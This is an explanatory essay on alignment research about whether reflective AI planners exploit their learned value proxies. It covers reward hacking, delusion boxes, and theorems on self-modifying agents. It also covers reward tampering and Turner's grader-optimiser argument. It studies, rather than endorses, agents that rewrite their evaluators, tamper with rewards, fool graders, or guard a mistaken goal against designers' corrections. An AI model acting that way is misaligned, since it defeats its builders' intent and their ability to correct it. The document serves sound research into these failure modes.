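# Can a reflectively aware AI planner choose to exploit its own learned value proxies?

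## What it means for a planner to exploit its own values

In artificial intelligence, a planner is a system, or part of one, that chooses between actions by predicting the outcome of each and rating those outcomes. Chess programs work this way, as do many designs for robots and more general agents. In chess, the ratings come from the rules, which define what counts as winning. Nobody can write down such a rule for most goals that people care about, so engineers train the part of the system that does the rating. The trained ratings are close to what the engineers intended but differ in places, and as a result some plans score far higher than they deserve.

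Researchers disagree about what a capable planner would do with plans that exploit its own learned value proxies. Some expect it to find these plans and carry them out, because its search selects for high scores. Others think that a planner that understands its own workings well would recognise many of them as ways of fooling itself and would not carry them out. They disagree partly because people use "exploit" to mean at least three different things.

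### One decision, step by step

One example is a planner trained to make diamonds. The literature on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, often uses this example because the goal is simple. *Diamond maximizer*, an entry on the alignment website Arbital, measures diamond by counting the carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. This goal doesn't involve taste or ethics, so if the planner goes wrong, the complexity of human values can't be the cause.

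The planner has three parts: a world model that predicts what would follow from an action, a search procedure that proposes plans, and an evaluator that turns a predicted outcome into a number. Other authors call the evaluator a value function, reward model or grader. Beren Millidge shows how such parts fit together in a few lines of code in *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022), and the diamond planner can follow the same loop. It has a high-pressure press, a stock of graphite and a month's electricity. It reads its sensors and updates its estimate of the workshop's state. The search procedure proposes plans, such as running the press on its usual setting or trying a new catalyst. For each plan, the world model produces a rollout, which is a simulation of the coming month. The evaluator scores each rollout, the planner carries out the plan with the highest score, and the loop starts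 again with fresh sensor readings.

Evaluators can also score steps that come long before a finished diamond. The online essay *My AGI Threat Model* describes an agent whose value function works on the variables inside its world model, so even an abstract step such as differentiating both sides of an equation has a value. A diamond planner of that design could score "read up on catalysts" or "keep searching for another hour" with the same value function it uses to score diamonds.

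### Why the evaluator is a proxy

Millidge points out that the code in his essay relies on a large hidden assumption, that its utility function can put a consistent value on any state of the world. He calls such a function a utility oracle and argues that nobody could build one by hand for complex goals, though he admits he cannot prove this.

He asks what the function would take as its input. His example is paperclips, but the argument carries over easily to diamonds. If the input is what the sensors pick up, a diamond counts only while a camera points at it, and the planner does best by keeping its cameras on its pile. Adding a camera, or removing one for repair, would upset this scheme. If the input is instead the planner's internal picture of the world, diamonds in the next room also count. But the builders would have to know in advance how a world model that does not yet exist will represent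 diamonds, and the representation may change as the planner learns. Arbital's definition does not solve this problem, because it refers to carbon atoms, and the planner's model may have no variable that corresponds to a carbon atom. Arbital treats linking the goal to the model as an open problem even for a planner with unlimited computing power.

The builders train the evaluator on examples, each a situation with a score. Even board-game programs need an evaluator, because they search through possible moves and have to rate positions long before anyone has won. Millidge notes that the designers of the chess computer Deep Blue wrote its rating formula by hand, while the Go program AlphaGo learned its own from data. Neither program had access to the true value of a position.

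Training produces a value proxy, a learned stand-in that agrees with the intended goal in familiar cases and departs from it in others. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes this step as compressing a rich structure of values into a single number or a pass-or-fail check. Some of that structure must be lost. For example, if every diamond in the training examples was clear, hard and glittering, the evaluator may have learned to recognize those traits rather than diamonds, and no score in the training set would have exposed the difference.

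A proxy that is good enough for comparing ten ordinary plans may be poor at comparing a million strange ones. It underrates some plans and overrates others, but the overrated ones are more likely to be ranked at the top, a selection effect that decision theorists call the optimizer's curse. Millidge argues more strongly that the planner in effect acts as an adversary to its own reward model, because finding odd circumstances in which the model is wrong is often easier than doing the job. Planning also exploits errors in an imperfect world model, and would do so even if the evaluator were flawless. Sorting plans by score is enough to produce these effects, even without malice.

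It is less clear how much damage this causes. Millidge expects a planner that overpowers its evaluator in this way to act incoherently, because it is fitting its actions to noise. He concludes that the quality of the evaluator limits what the planner can achieve. That seems right when the evaluator's errors are noise. But if the evaluator has learned "clear, hard and glittering" as its target, that target is coherent, and a planner could pursue it competently for years.

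### Three things that "exploit" can mean

Suppose the diamond planner has four plans for the month. The figures below are invented, and a plan scores one point for each gram of diamond the evaluator estimates is there.

| Plan | What it would really produce | Score at planning time | Score a month later | Diamond, by the builders' standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the press as usual | 400 g of diamond | 400 | 400 | 400 g |
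| Try the new catalyst | 150 g of diamond and a fouled press | 600 | 150 | 150 g |
| Grow moissanite | 5,000 g of moissanite | 5,000 | 5,000 | none |
| Rewrite the evaluator | nothing | 0 | 1,000,000 | none |

A self-deception plan raises later scores by changing or misleading the evaluator, without producing what the agent now values. Rewriting the evaluator is one such plan, and the agent holding a photograph of a heap of diamonds in front of its own cameras is another. These plans are errors by the values the planner holds when it makes the choice. The current evaluator gives the rewriting plan a score of zero because the predicted workshop contains no diamonds. The score of a million would come from the rewritten evaluator, which does not exist yet. The builders would object too, but the plan would be self-deception even if there were no builders.

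If the search had never proposed moissanite, the catalyst would have the highest score at planning time, and a planner that picked it would be choosing an overrated plan by accident. It would expect 600 grams. The error might come from the world model leaving out the fouling, or from the evaluator, which was trained on small stones, scoring the prediction of a large one too highly. Here too the planner would fall short by its own standard, because with the right facts it would have scored the catalyst at 150 and run the press as usual. Unlike in self-deception, the error would play no part in the planner's reasons.

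Accidental and deliberate exploitation can be hard to distinguish. During planning, some rollouts might trigger a flaw in the evaluator and get an enormous score for a worthless month. Finding one by chance is an accident, but a planner that looks for such rollouts because they score well is deliberately misleading its own evaluator. This self-deception happens before the planner acts in the workshop.

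Moissanite is silicon carbide, a crystal that jewellers sell as a substitute for diamond. Each of its carbon atoms is bonded to four silicon atoms, so none of them count as diamond under Arbital's definition. An evaluator that learned "clear, hard and glittering" would still give moissanite a full score. An outcome like this is an endorsed substitute, meaning that the designers did not want it but it counts as success by the agent's own values. The planner's world model may have predicted every atom of the crystal correctly, and nothing the planner learns later need disappoint it, so the outcome is an error only by the designers' standard.

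An observer who sees only a shed full of moissanite can't tell which of these happened. One could test this by correcting the planner's beliefs. The planner would change its plan if it had mistaken moissanite for diamond, and carry on if it endorses moissanite. But the test depends on an assumption about what the planner's own standard is. If the evaluator's output determines what the planner values, the planner can overrate a plan only by mispredicting its outcome or considering too little of it. If the planner instead treats the evaluator as a fallible estimate of some further standard, the evaluator can be wrong by the planner's own lights, and growing moissanite might be an accident after all.

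### What reflective awareness consists of

A reflective planner predicts its own future thoughts, choices and evaluations, and uses these predictions to make decisions, including decisions about how to plan. This takes several abilities, and a system can have some without the others.

The diamond planner can predict its later choices. Before buying a second press, it would benefit from predicting whether it will run both presses or whether something else will look better by then.

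A planner can predict how its evaluations will change, whether from tampering or from ordinary learning. *My AGI Threat Model* assumes that the learned parts of an agent keep learning after its release, so a month of handling other crystals might be enough to change how the planner scores things. The planner need not agree with an evaluation it predicts. It can predict that it will give the rewritten workshop a million points and still give the workshop zero now.

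The planner can know that its evaluator makes errors. It may know this in general (some of the highest scores are false) or know a specific error (scores for cloudy stones are three times too high). From the general knowledge alone, it can't tell which plans to distrust.

A reflectively aware planner can also choose how many plans to consider, where to get them and when to stop. The loop in Millidge's code does not allow this, since it always scores every candidate and picks the one with the highest score.

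Arbital's "unreflective diamond maximizer" is the opposite extreme from a reflective planner. It runs on an imaginary computer outside the world it acts on, so its predictions never include its own workings, and rewriting its evaluator is never among the plans it considers. A planner needs some self-knowledge to deceive itself deliberately, and that same self-knowledge might give it reason not to.

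None of these abilities requires consciousness. Each is either a prediction about a physical system or a setting that a program can adjust. Chess programs, for example, already decide how much of their remaining time to use on a move. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes today's large AI models as having some ability to reason about how they are being evaluated, but makes no claim about inner experience.

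### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

Reward hacking means getting a high score from a reward or test in a way that defeats its purpose. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes it as doing well by a proxy reward and poorly by the true one. It cites a formal condition from 2022, under which a proxy is hackable if, for some pair of policies (rules for choosing actions), the one that scores strictly higher on the proxy scores strictly lower on the true reward. Deliberate reward hacking resembles a self-deception plan, except that the scorer usually belongs to somebody else, so misleading it need not conflict with the agent's own values.

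Goal misgeneralisation means that an agent keeps its skills in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one intended in training. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* reports a semi-formal definition from another 2022 paper, in which the agent's behaviour makes better sense as the pursuit of a goal than as aimless, and the agent earns little true reward. Goal misgeneralisation resembles the endorsed substitute. A planner trained only in workshops without silicon would show it by competently filling a shed with moissanite. The 2026 survey lists goal misgeneralisation among the synonyms and near relations of reward hacking, but the two differ here because a planner can pursue moissanite without misleading any scorer.

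### The question in exact form

$V_0$ is the evaluator when the planner decides, and $V_p$ is the evaluator as it would be after plan $p$. On the figures above, a planner that picks the plan whose predicted outcome scores highest by $V_0$ will grow moissanite. A planner that picks the plan with the highest later score, by $V_p$, will rewrite its evaluator. This second planner is a grader-optimiser, an agent that aims for the high score itself. Neither planner runs the press as usual, which is the best of the four plans by the builders' standard.

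A planner may choose how widely to search, which affects how many plans it can expect to overrate by accident, even though it doesn't choose any particular accident. Overrated plans are therefore also relevant to whether a planner can choose to exploit its own value proxies.

The planner in question has a learned, imperfect evaluator, a world model good enough to cover the planner itself, and some degree of the reflective abilities described above. The question is when it would pursue a plan, or use a way of searching for plans, that it predicts will score higher than the result is worth, whether by its own current values or by its builders' standard.

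## Proofs about agents that can change their own goals

Whether the diamond planner rewrites its evaluator depends on which evaluator it uses to judge plans, the present one, $V_0$, or the later one, $V_p$. Researchers have studied this choice by proving theorems about idealized agents that can edit their own goals. The theorems apply most directly to self-deception plans. They cover whether an agent will keep the goal it was given, but not whether that goal was a good proxy for what the builders wanted.

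### Goal preservation and the delusion box

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals. According to the summary in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), an agent wants its future self to work towards the same goal because this makes success more likely. For example, an agent that wants diamonds in ten years depends on its future self to make most of them. If that future self wants something else, it will make fewer, so the agent has a reason to keep wanting diamonds. Omohundro made this argument in words rather than mathematics. It assumes that the agent predicts what its future self will do and judges the result by its current goal.

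In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described agents that would deceive themselves. They imagined a "delusion box" that sits between the agent and its environment and can replace any observation with another. The agent programs the box as part of each action. If its goal is to receive reward, it can program the box to show it the maximum reward at every step. The photograph of diamonds in front of the diamond planner's cameras is a crude delusion box.

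*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) presents Ring and Orseau's argument as a comparison of two values. Let $P$ be the probability the agent gives to the box existing, and let $r$ be the average reward it can earn honestly. Using the box is worth at least $P$, since the box gives a reward of 1 if it exists. Leaving it alone is worth at most $rP + (1-P)$, which assumes the agent would earn the full reward of 1 if there were no box. If $r$ is 0.6, for example, using the box is better once $P$ exceeds about 0.71, and the agent can raise $P$ close to 1 by exploring. Ring and Orseau reached the same conclusion about agents that seek a goal defined by their observations and agents that try to predict their next observation, but not about agents that seek knowledge. Hibbard notes that their arguments are not complete proofs.

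An agent can use the delusion box without changing its goal, because its goal was defined on observations and the box supplies them. Hibbard proposes defining utility on the agent's learned model of the environment instead. In one of his examples, the agent can observe a bit in the environment that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent scores a point whenever its previous action matches the bit. If it watches the bit, it can predict three steps out of four and guess the other, for an average of 0.875. If it feeds itself false observations, its average drops to 0.5, so it has a reason to avoid the box. Hibbard showed this only for two small examples. He also points out that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to observe, and so would lose this reason to avoid the box.

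Hibbard's Proposition 4 shows that, under certain conditions, an agent with a sound utility function will not replace it with one that favours delusion. In his model, a policy picks both the next action and the policy that will take over afterwards. If the best policy, A, could gain by handing over to another policy, B, then B would have to do strictly better than A after some observation. But A already picks the best available combination of action and successor at that point, so B can't do better.

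The proof requires a constant discount rate and an environment that can't read or alter the agent's program. It also requires the agent to change its policy only for a strict improvement. Hibbard defends this rule by asking why an agent would bother to modify itself for no gain. However, the proof depends heavily on the rule, because it makes the agent keep its current policy whenever an alternative is equally good.

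### A model of an agent that edits itself

Everitt, Filan and colleagues dropped the tie-breaking rule and asked which features of an agent keep it from changing its goal. In their model, the agent takes an action $a_t$ at each step $t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, its sensor input. For each action, it believes every percept has some probability of following. A utility function $u$ assigns each history of actions and percepts a number between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies utility by a discount factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay, so a utility of 1 at every step has a total discounted value of $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$.

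Each action has two parts:

$$a_t = (\check{a}_t,\; u_{t+1})$$

The first part, $\check{a}_t$, acts on the world, for example by moving a chess piece. The second part, $u_{t+1}$, is the utility function the agent will have at the next step. To keep its goal, the agent picks $u_{t+1} = u_t$. In a parallel version of the model, the agent picks its next policy, $\pi_{t+1}$, instead of its next utility function.

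This makes self-modification far easier than it would be in practice, since the agent can make any change at any time with no penalty. Everitt and colleagues overstate the ability on purpose. They reason that if an agent with this much freedom leaves its goal alone, an agent with less freedom will too.

They also assume that neither the agent's utility nor its beliefs depend on the modifications themselves, so the utility function can't penalize tampering. A penalty would be an easy fix, but it might also discourage useful changes, such as making the program run faster. They measure the agent's performance by applying its original utility function, $u_1$, to the actions that the agent and its successors actually take.

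### Three ways to value the future

When an agent that can change itself evaluates a plan, it must decide whether to judge a future step by its current utility function or by the one it will have then. It must also decide whether to expect its future actions to come from its current policy or its future one. Everitt and colleagues define three value functions that differ on these two points.

In the formulas below, $h$ is the history before step $k$ and $h'$ is the history after it. $Q$ is the value of an action, $V$ is the value of what follows, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the percepts the agent considers possible. At step $t$, the agent evaluates step $k$, which is either the current step or a future one.

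A hedonistic agent judges each step by the utility function it will have after any modification:

$$Q^{\text{he}}(h, a_k) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_{k+1}(h') + \gamma V^{\text{he},\pi}(h')\,\right]$$

An ignorant agent judges every step by its present utility function, and expects its present policy, $\pi$, to go on choosing its actions:

$$Q^{\text{ig}}_t(h, a_k) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_t(h') + \gamma V_t^{\text{ig},\pi}(h')\,\right]$$

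A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but expects the policy that results from its modification, $\pi_{k+1}$, to take over:

$$Q^{\text{re}}_t(h, a_k) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_t(h') + \gamma V_t^{\text{re},\pi_{k+1}}(h')\,\right]$$

The hedonistic agent is similar to the grader-optimiser that picks plans by $V_p$. The ignorant and realistic agents both judge plans by $V_0$, but only the realistic agent correctly predicts its own later behaviour.

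Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a generally intelligent program that plays chess through a text interface. It types moves such as "Knight F3" and receives the state of the game and a reward between 0 and 1. Its utility function returns the latest reward. The designers want it to find good chess moves, but the interface has a bug that lets the program type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

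The figures in this example are invented, because the paper gives none. With a discount factor of 0.9, a constant utility of 1 per step adds up to 10. Good play earns an average of 0.6 a step, or 6 in total, and indifferent play earns 0.1 a step, or 1 in total. After the rewrite, every move would give the program full utility, so it would have no reason to play well and would play indifferently. The values in the table cover the next step onward.

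| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects its actions to come from | Rewriting the goal | Leaving it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | future utility function | either policy, with the same result | 10 | 6 |
| Ignorant | present utility function | present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | present utility function | future policy | 1 | 6 |

The hedonistic agent expects a utility of 1 at every step if it rewrites its goal, so it does. The ignorant agent expects to play just as well afterwards, so it is indifferent between rewriting its goal and keeping it. The realistic agent predicts that it would start playing badly, which would be a loss by its current goal, so it keeps that goal.

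### What the theorems prove

By Theorem 14, a policy that always switches to the utility function "always 1" is optimal for the hedonistic agent, whatever else the agent does in the world. The proof is that utility never exceeds 1, so no policy can be worth more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the rewriting policy reaches this maximum.

In the original definition, the hedonistic agent doesn't take into account how a modification will affect its later actions. Everitt and colleagues note that an equivalent result holds for a version that predicts its later actions correctly, so the problem isn't a lack of foresight. In the chess example, this version would know that it was about to play badly, but it would still value rewriting its goal at 10 because it judges the future by its future goal.

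It is less clear what a hedonistic agent would do after the rewrite. It might care only about surviving to enjoy its new utility, which could make it hard to stop, or it might not care whether anyone shuts it down. Everitt and colleagues leave open which conditions lead to which result.

Theorem 15 shows that the ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in the modification they make at one step. This value depends on the percepts the agent expects, the actions it expects to take and its present utility function. The modification changes none of these, because the agent assumes that it will keep following its present policy. It might therefore damage its own circuitry as a side effect of pursuing something else, because it has no reason to avoid doing so.

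By Theorem 16, if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic value function, every later policy it adopts will also choose optimal actions by its original utility function, $u_1$. The agent may still change its code, but only in ways that don't make it do worse by $u_1$.

The proof is by induction on time steps. The first policy is optimal by assumption. Suppose the policy at some later step is also optimal, and the agent could replace it with a successor that would make a bad choice after some percept. The agent assigns this percept a nonzero probability, so the bad choice lowers the successor's expected value below that of the first policy. An optimal policy would not select this successor, so the next policy must also be optimal.

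Theorem 16 is stronger than Hibbard's result because it covers all optimal policies, however they break ties, while Hibbard showed that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unchanged. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's result also holds for ignorant agents, which have an optimal policy that never modifies itself but also others that do.

They admit that part of their result is nearly tautological. They define the realistic value function as the original utility that the agent and its successors can really expect to achieve, so an agent that maximizes it does well by that measure. The theorem is still useful because it separates two conditions that are easy to confuse. To keep its goal reliably, an agent must predict the effects of changing itself and judge those effects by its present goal. The hedonistic agent can meet the first condition and still rewrite its goal, while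 the ignorant agent meets the second but is indifferent to whether its goal changes.

### Agents that ignore changes to their goals

A realistic agent protects its goal from everyone, including designers who want to correct it. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues look for designs that allow correction. Reinforcement learning trains agents by reward. The reward function, which turns the state of the world into a number, plays the role of the utility function.

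They start with an agent that uses its current reward function to evaluate every future it simulates, an idea they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-rewriting programs. Such an agent may undo its own work if its reward function changes from one step to the next. For example, it might push rocks into a goal area while rocks earn a reward, and then clear them out to make room for diamonds. The paper calls this time-inconsistency and distinguishes two ways of dealing with it.

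An agent that considers future changes, which is the same as the realistic agent, predicts that a new reward function would make it act differently. An agent that ignores future changes plans as if its current reward function would control all its later actions, even though it will act on whatever reward function it has by then.

To show how this affects the agent's incentives, Everitt and colleagues draw diagrams of what causes what. An agent has a reason to influence something only if its actions can affect that thing, and that thing can in turn affect the reward the agent is maximizing. For an agent that considers changes, there is a path of this kind:

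today's action → tomorrow's reward function → tomorrow's action → the state of the world → today's measure of reward

The agent can therefore gain by keeping tomorrow's reward function the same as today's. An agent that ignores changes to its reward function assumes that tomorrow's action will be based on today's reward function. In its calculations, tomorrow's reward function has no effect on anything it cares about, so it has no reason to prevent or cause a change.

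The 2021 paper applies this to a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user stands on the grid and corrects the mistake if the agent walks past. Two other squares let the agent switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

An ordinary reinforcement learner that maximizes the reward it will receive switches both rewards to +1 and collects everything. The agent that considers changes avoids the user and the switches, and gathers rocks. The agent that ignores changes makes no effort to avoid the user or reach the switches. The user corrects its reward function, and it gathers diamonds as intended.

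Ignoring changes has the same form as the ignorant value function in the 2016 paper. That paper treated the resulting indifference as a risk, since the agent might damage itself by accident, while the later one uses it to let designers correct the agent. Both assessments seem right, because an agent that doesn't resist its designers' corrections won't resist a harmful accident either. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. They suggest that some common learning algorithms may already lean toward one of these options.

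The 2016 paper notes that an agent could use the ignorant value function even if its world model includes self-modification. It could predict that the user will change its goal but not use that prediction when choosing what to do. Such an agent would be less than fully reflective by design.

These results hold only if the agent can't use its reward function for anything else. For instance, if other agents can inspect its reward function, an agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. An agent that considers changes to its reward function might also alter it to see how the user reacts, if the reaction would reveal something useful about the world.

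The 2021 paper also describes agents that treat the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it. On the grid, such an agent would go to the user as soon as possible if it knew the user's correction was trustworthy. It has a standard other than its current estimate, so it can regard the estimate as wrong. But the designers have to specify how the user's behaviour relates to what the user wants. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a correction it should have accepted.

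### Planning with a distrusted later self

The realistic agent's choice rests on a prediction about its later self, and predictions can be pessimistic. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study idealized agents that use one model to predict both the world and their own actions. One of their designs, the one-step planner, chooses only its next action deliberately and relies on its self-prediction for everything after that. It values an action $a$ as

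$$Q_\rho(h, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,(1-\gamma)\,r + \gamma V_\rho(h')\,\right]$$

Here $r$ is the next reward, and $V_\rho$ is the value of the future if the world and the agent both behave as the model predicts. The factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the total between 0 and 1. So an agent that expects to act badly later will assign a low value to any plan that depends on it acting well later.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the diamond planner can keep its old press, which earns a reward of 0.5 a month, or spend a month rebuilding it. Rebuilding earns nothing in the first month, then 1 a month if the planner maintains the new press and 0.2 a month if it neglects the press. With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the old press is worth a discounted average of 0.5 a month. Rebuilding is worth 0.9 if the planner expects to maintain the new press and 0.18 if it expects to neglect it. The planner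 will therefore keep the old press if it thinks it has less than about a 44 per cent chance of maintaining the new one.

If the planner is right about itself, keeping the old press is sensible, though the planner still gets less value than a reliable one would. If it is wrong about itself, it gives up nearly half the value it could have had.

An agent's distrust of its own later actions can also weaken its reason to keep its goals. In the chess example, a realistic agent that expects to play badly whatever its goal is would assign a value of 1 to both keeping the goal and rewriting it. Theorem 16 excludes this case because it assumes that the agent's policy is optimal and that the agent predicts its later actions correctly.

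Meulemans and colleagues also describe planners that are less exposed to this problem. Some plan several steps ahead before relying on self-prediction, and others plan the entire future and ignore their self-prediction. An agent's predictions also become accurate with experience if its initial hypotheses include the truth about itself and the world.

However, that experience depends on the path the agent takes, and a planner that never rebuilds its press may never learn how well it would look after a new one. Meulemans and colleagues describe a similar trap involving rewards, in which an agent believes that any change in its behaviour would be disastrous, so it never tests the belief. They show that, under additional assumptions, limited planners eventually choose as well as one that plans infinitely far ahead, so the distrust need not last.

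### Limits of the goal-preservation theorem

Theorem 16 assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do to it. Everitt and colleagues list relaxing this assumption as an important next step. A small error in predicting these effects could change the agent's choice. Suppose that rewriting the chess program's goal also made it faster, which is worth an extra 0.2 by its present goal. If the program were 97 per cent confident that it would still play well, rewriting would be worth $0.97 \times 6 + 0.03 \times 1 + 0.2 = 6.05$, slightly more than the 6 for leaving the goal alone. A realistic agent could therefore lose its goal through a miscalculation, without wanting to deceive itself.

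The guarantee that each successor acts well after every percept also holds only if the earlier actions were the ones the agent chose. A successor might behave badly in situations that its predecessors would never have brought about. Everitt and colleagues say that this should never affect the agent's real actions, which is true inside the model. But in a real machine, a motor fault could make the agent perform an action it did not choose and lead to such a situation.

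Tampering with inputs is a larger gap. The chess program's utility function returns the latest reward, and Theorem 16 shows only that the program will not change this function. If the program could alter the chess server so that every move earned a reward of 1, its unchanged utility function would assign this a value of 10, compared with 6 for playing well. A realistic agent would therefore keep its goal but tamper with its rewards. The delusion box works the same way. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge the gap and treat it as a separate problem. Hibbard's approach of defining utility on a model of the world addresses it, provided the utility function picks out the right part of the model.

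The theorem also implies that a realistic agent will preserve a wrong goal as firmly as a right one, because it measures success by $u_1$. If the designers made a mistake in $u_1$, the agent will resist their attempts to fix it. If learning is meant to improve the goal by gradually replacing the initial utility function, the agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. A diamond planner whose first evaluator rewards anything clear, hard and glittering would have reason to switch off its own learning before it could tell diamond from moissanite, which its present values accept as a substitute.

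## The argument that a reflective planner avoids fooling itself

Theorem 16 applies to agents that might replace their goals. But a planner can fool its evaluator without altering it, by thinking through a plan whose simulated outcome triggers one of the evaluator's flaws. In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued that a planner that understands its own thinking has good reason to avoid such plans. He made the argument in words rather than mathematics, and other researchers soon challenged parts of it.

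### Turner's argument

Turner uses "value" or "shard" for any influence inside an agent that shapes its decisions across a range of situations. Someone who values candy, for example, might have thousands of small habits that years of rewards have built up. One habit makes getting candy a goal whenever the person is hungry and some is within reach. Another makes the person's mouth water at the word "candy". The person would still value candy without the mouth-watering habit, so Turner concludes that a value can work without being perfect in every situation.

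For the diamond planner, the argument runs as follows:

1. The planner's values steer its thinking, including which plans it develops and how it improves them.
2. Choosing what to think about next is itself a decision, so the planner's values steer that as well.
3. A reflective planner can predict where a line of thought will lead. It predicts that looking for plans that fool its evaluator would yield fewer diamonds than looking for better ways to make them.
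4. The planner's diamond value therefore counts against looking for such plans, and the planner spends its time on something else.

Turner expects the same of any smart, reflective agent, whatever it values. A planner that wanted paperclips would avoid fooling itself about paperclips.

In one of Turner's examples, the planner could imagine building a superintelligent machine and work out in detail what the machine would say. The imagined machine might be persuasive enough to convince the planner that building it is a wonderful idea. If the planner thinks this plan through, Turner has it score the plan at the largest number the computer can store. If the planner only asks whether thinking the plan through would be wise, the score is −1, because the planner predicts that the machine would fool it.

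This protects the planner only if it considers whether to think about the plan before it starts thinking about it. It has to recognize the danger from a rough description, while its evaluator is still working properly. Turner gives a similar example of a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive. If the man knows this and isn't already in the house, he will stay away. A planner that was already thinking about the persuasive machine, or that did not know such thoughts were dangerous, would not have this protection.

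The argument covers deliberate self-deception but not every mistake. Turner accepts that a diamond planner might pick an overrated plan by accident, just as he might reject a good research project because he considered it in a bad mood. He expects these errors to be fairly small, because the planner isn't trying to make them larger.

One person objected that knowing about the optimizer's curse makes no practical difference, because the best choice is still the plan with the highest predicted value. Turner replied that a small error differs from the largest possible one. A planner that partly understands how it makes mistakes can also choose to consider plans it is less likely to misjudge. How much this helps depends on how widely the planner searches and how its errors vary.

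### Caring about work and caring about being judged to work

To show which agents the argument applies to, Turner imagines a mother whose son is misbehaving at school and who can choose what he will care about. She could make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would judge to be working hard and behaving well. Turner calls the boy "value-child" in the first case and "evaluation-child" in the second.

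The two boys would behave alike on an ordinary school day. But if evaluation-child thought of a plan that his mother would wrongly judge to be extremely hard-working, he would have every reason to carry it out, because he wants a high rating. Value-child would have no use for a plan that only fooled her. To make evaluation-child work hard, his mother would have to judge every plan he could think of correctly, or at least make sure that the plan she rated highest involved real work.

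The planner that picks plans by $V_p$ would rewrite its evaluator. Evaluation-child, a grader-optimiser, can instead leave his mother's standards unchanged and look for cases where she would misapply them. The grader doesn't even have to exist. For example, an agent might aim for plans that Albert Einstein would have rated highly after thinking about them for a while. Nobody can tamper with Einstein's judgement now, but the agent could still look for arguments that would have misled him.

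Turner was about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against planners of comparable intelligence, and about 90 per cent confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the planner. He concluded that designers should give up on agents that aim to get a high score from a grader.

He also wrote a long account of how value-child might think on his first morning at school. The boy's friends start talking about the video game Fortnite. The boy predicts that if he stays with them, he will daydream about games in his maths class and learn less, so he asks one of them about a homework problem and starts to walk away. He only feels uncomfortable and wants an excuse to leave, and doesn't notice himself calculating any of this. But his choice depends on a prediction of his own later thoughts, which he judges by what he cares about now.

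Value-child could still make terrible mistakes. In one reader's example, he learns from a popular book that brain surgery can improve concentration, asks a friend to operate on him, and dies. Turner agreed that this could happen and that the plan would be overrated, but he argued that the boy hadn't been looking for a plan that would fool him.

However, this defence is less convincing for an agent with several values. Turner describes a person who wants a gold laptop and also wants to help others. Wanting the laptop might make them dwell on how buying it would stimulate the economy, so that the purchase also appeals to their generosity. One value has then distorted the person's judgement of how well the purchase serves another, which people usually call motivated reasoning. Turner thinks this would stop once an agent was smart enough to work out a settlement between its values. Until then,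 an agent with several values could have a motive to mislead part of its own evaluator, unlike the diamond planner, which has only one value.

### What Turner's code protects against

Turner wrote short pseudocode, an informal sketch of a program, for an agent that values diamonds. The program starts with a plan to do nothing and gives it a score. A learned generator then suggests five changes to the plan. For each change, the world model predicts what would happen and the evaluator scores the result. If the score goes up, the program continues from the changed plan.

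The code as printed has two slips. It predicts the consequences of the old plan instead of the changed one, so if the predictions are consistent, no change can raise the score. It also carries out the plan after a single batch of suggestions, although according to a comment in the code, it should continue until the generator finds no further improvement. Turner offered the code as a rough attempt that leaves a lot out, and its intended behavior is clear.

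Suppose the corrected program runs in the diamond workshop. Its first plan scores 0. The generator then outputs a plan to run the press as usual, which scores 400, so the program accepts it. The next plan is to use the new catalyst. It scores 600, so the program accepts it too, although the catalyst would really produce 150 grams. A plan to rewrite the evaluator would score 0, and the program would reject it.

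The program therefore avoids rewriting its evaluator for the same reason as any planner that judges outcomes by $V_0$, and it doesn't need to reflect to do so. But it still moves step by step towards higher scores, and some of those steps may exploit errors. The program also conflicts with another of Turner's claims, that maximizing a value makes no literal sense because a value need not produce a number. In his code the diamond value produces a number, and the program accepts whatever raises it.

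Comparing scores doesn't protect the planner from a plan that corrupts the evaluator while the planner is thinking about it. Such a plan would get an enormous score, and the program would accept it at once. The protection has to come before the planner considers the plan. The generator could never suggest plans of this kind, or the program could use its self-knowledge when deciding how to search. In Turner's code, a plan can consist of running a different search, so the world model could predict that a certain kind of search would end in self-deception, and the evaluator could give that search a low score. The code calls a generator and a world model but doesn't specify how the generator would avoid such plans or how the world model would make such predictions.

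Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought the code described an ordinary goal-directed planner and expected Turner to count it as a grader-optimiser. He asked what would have to change to make it one. Turner first answered that the program would have to score plans by the predicted output of a diamond grader instead of the predicted number of diamonds.

Shah replied that this was a small difference. In one version, the program uses its world model to predict how many diamonds a plan will produce, and in the other it predicts what the grader will output. Either way, it uses these predictions to choose plans, and relies on some part of the system to detect plans that would fool it. The second version might work well too if the grader could also reflect on plans and gave low scores to those that would lead to someone tricking or replacing the grader.

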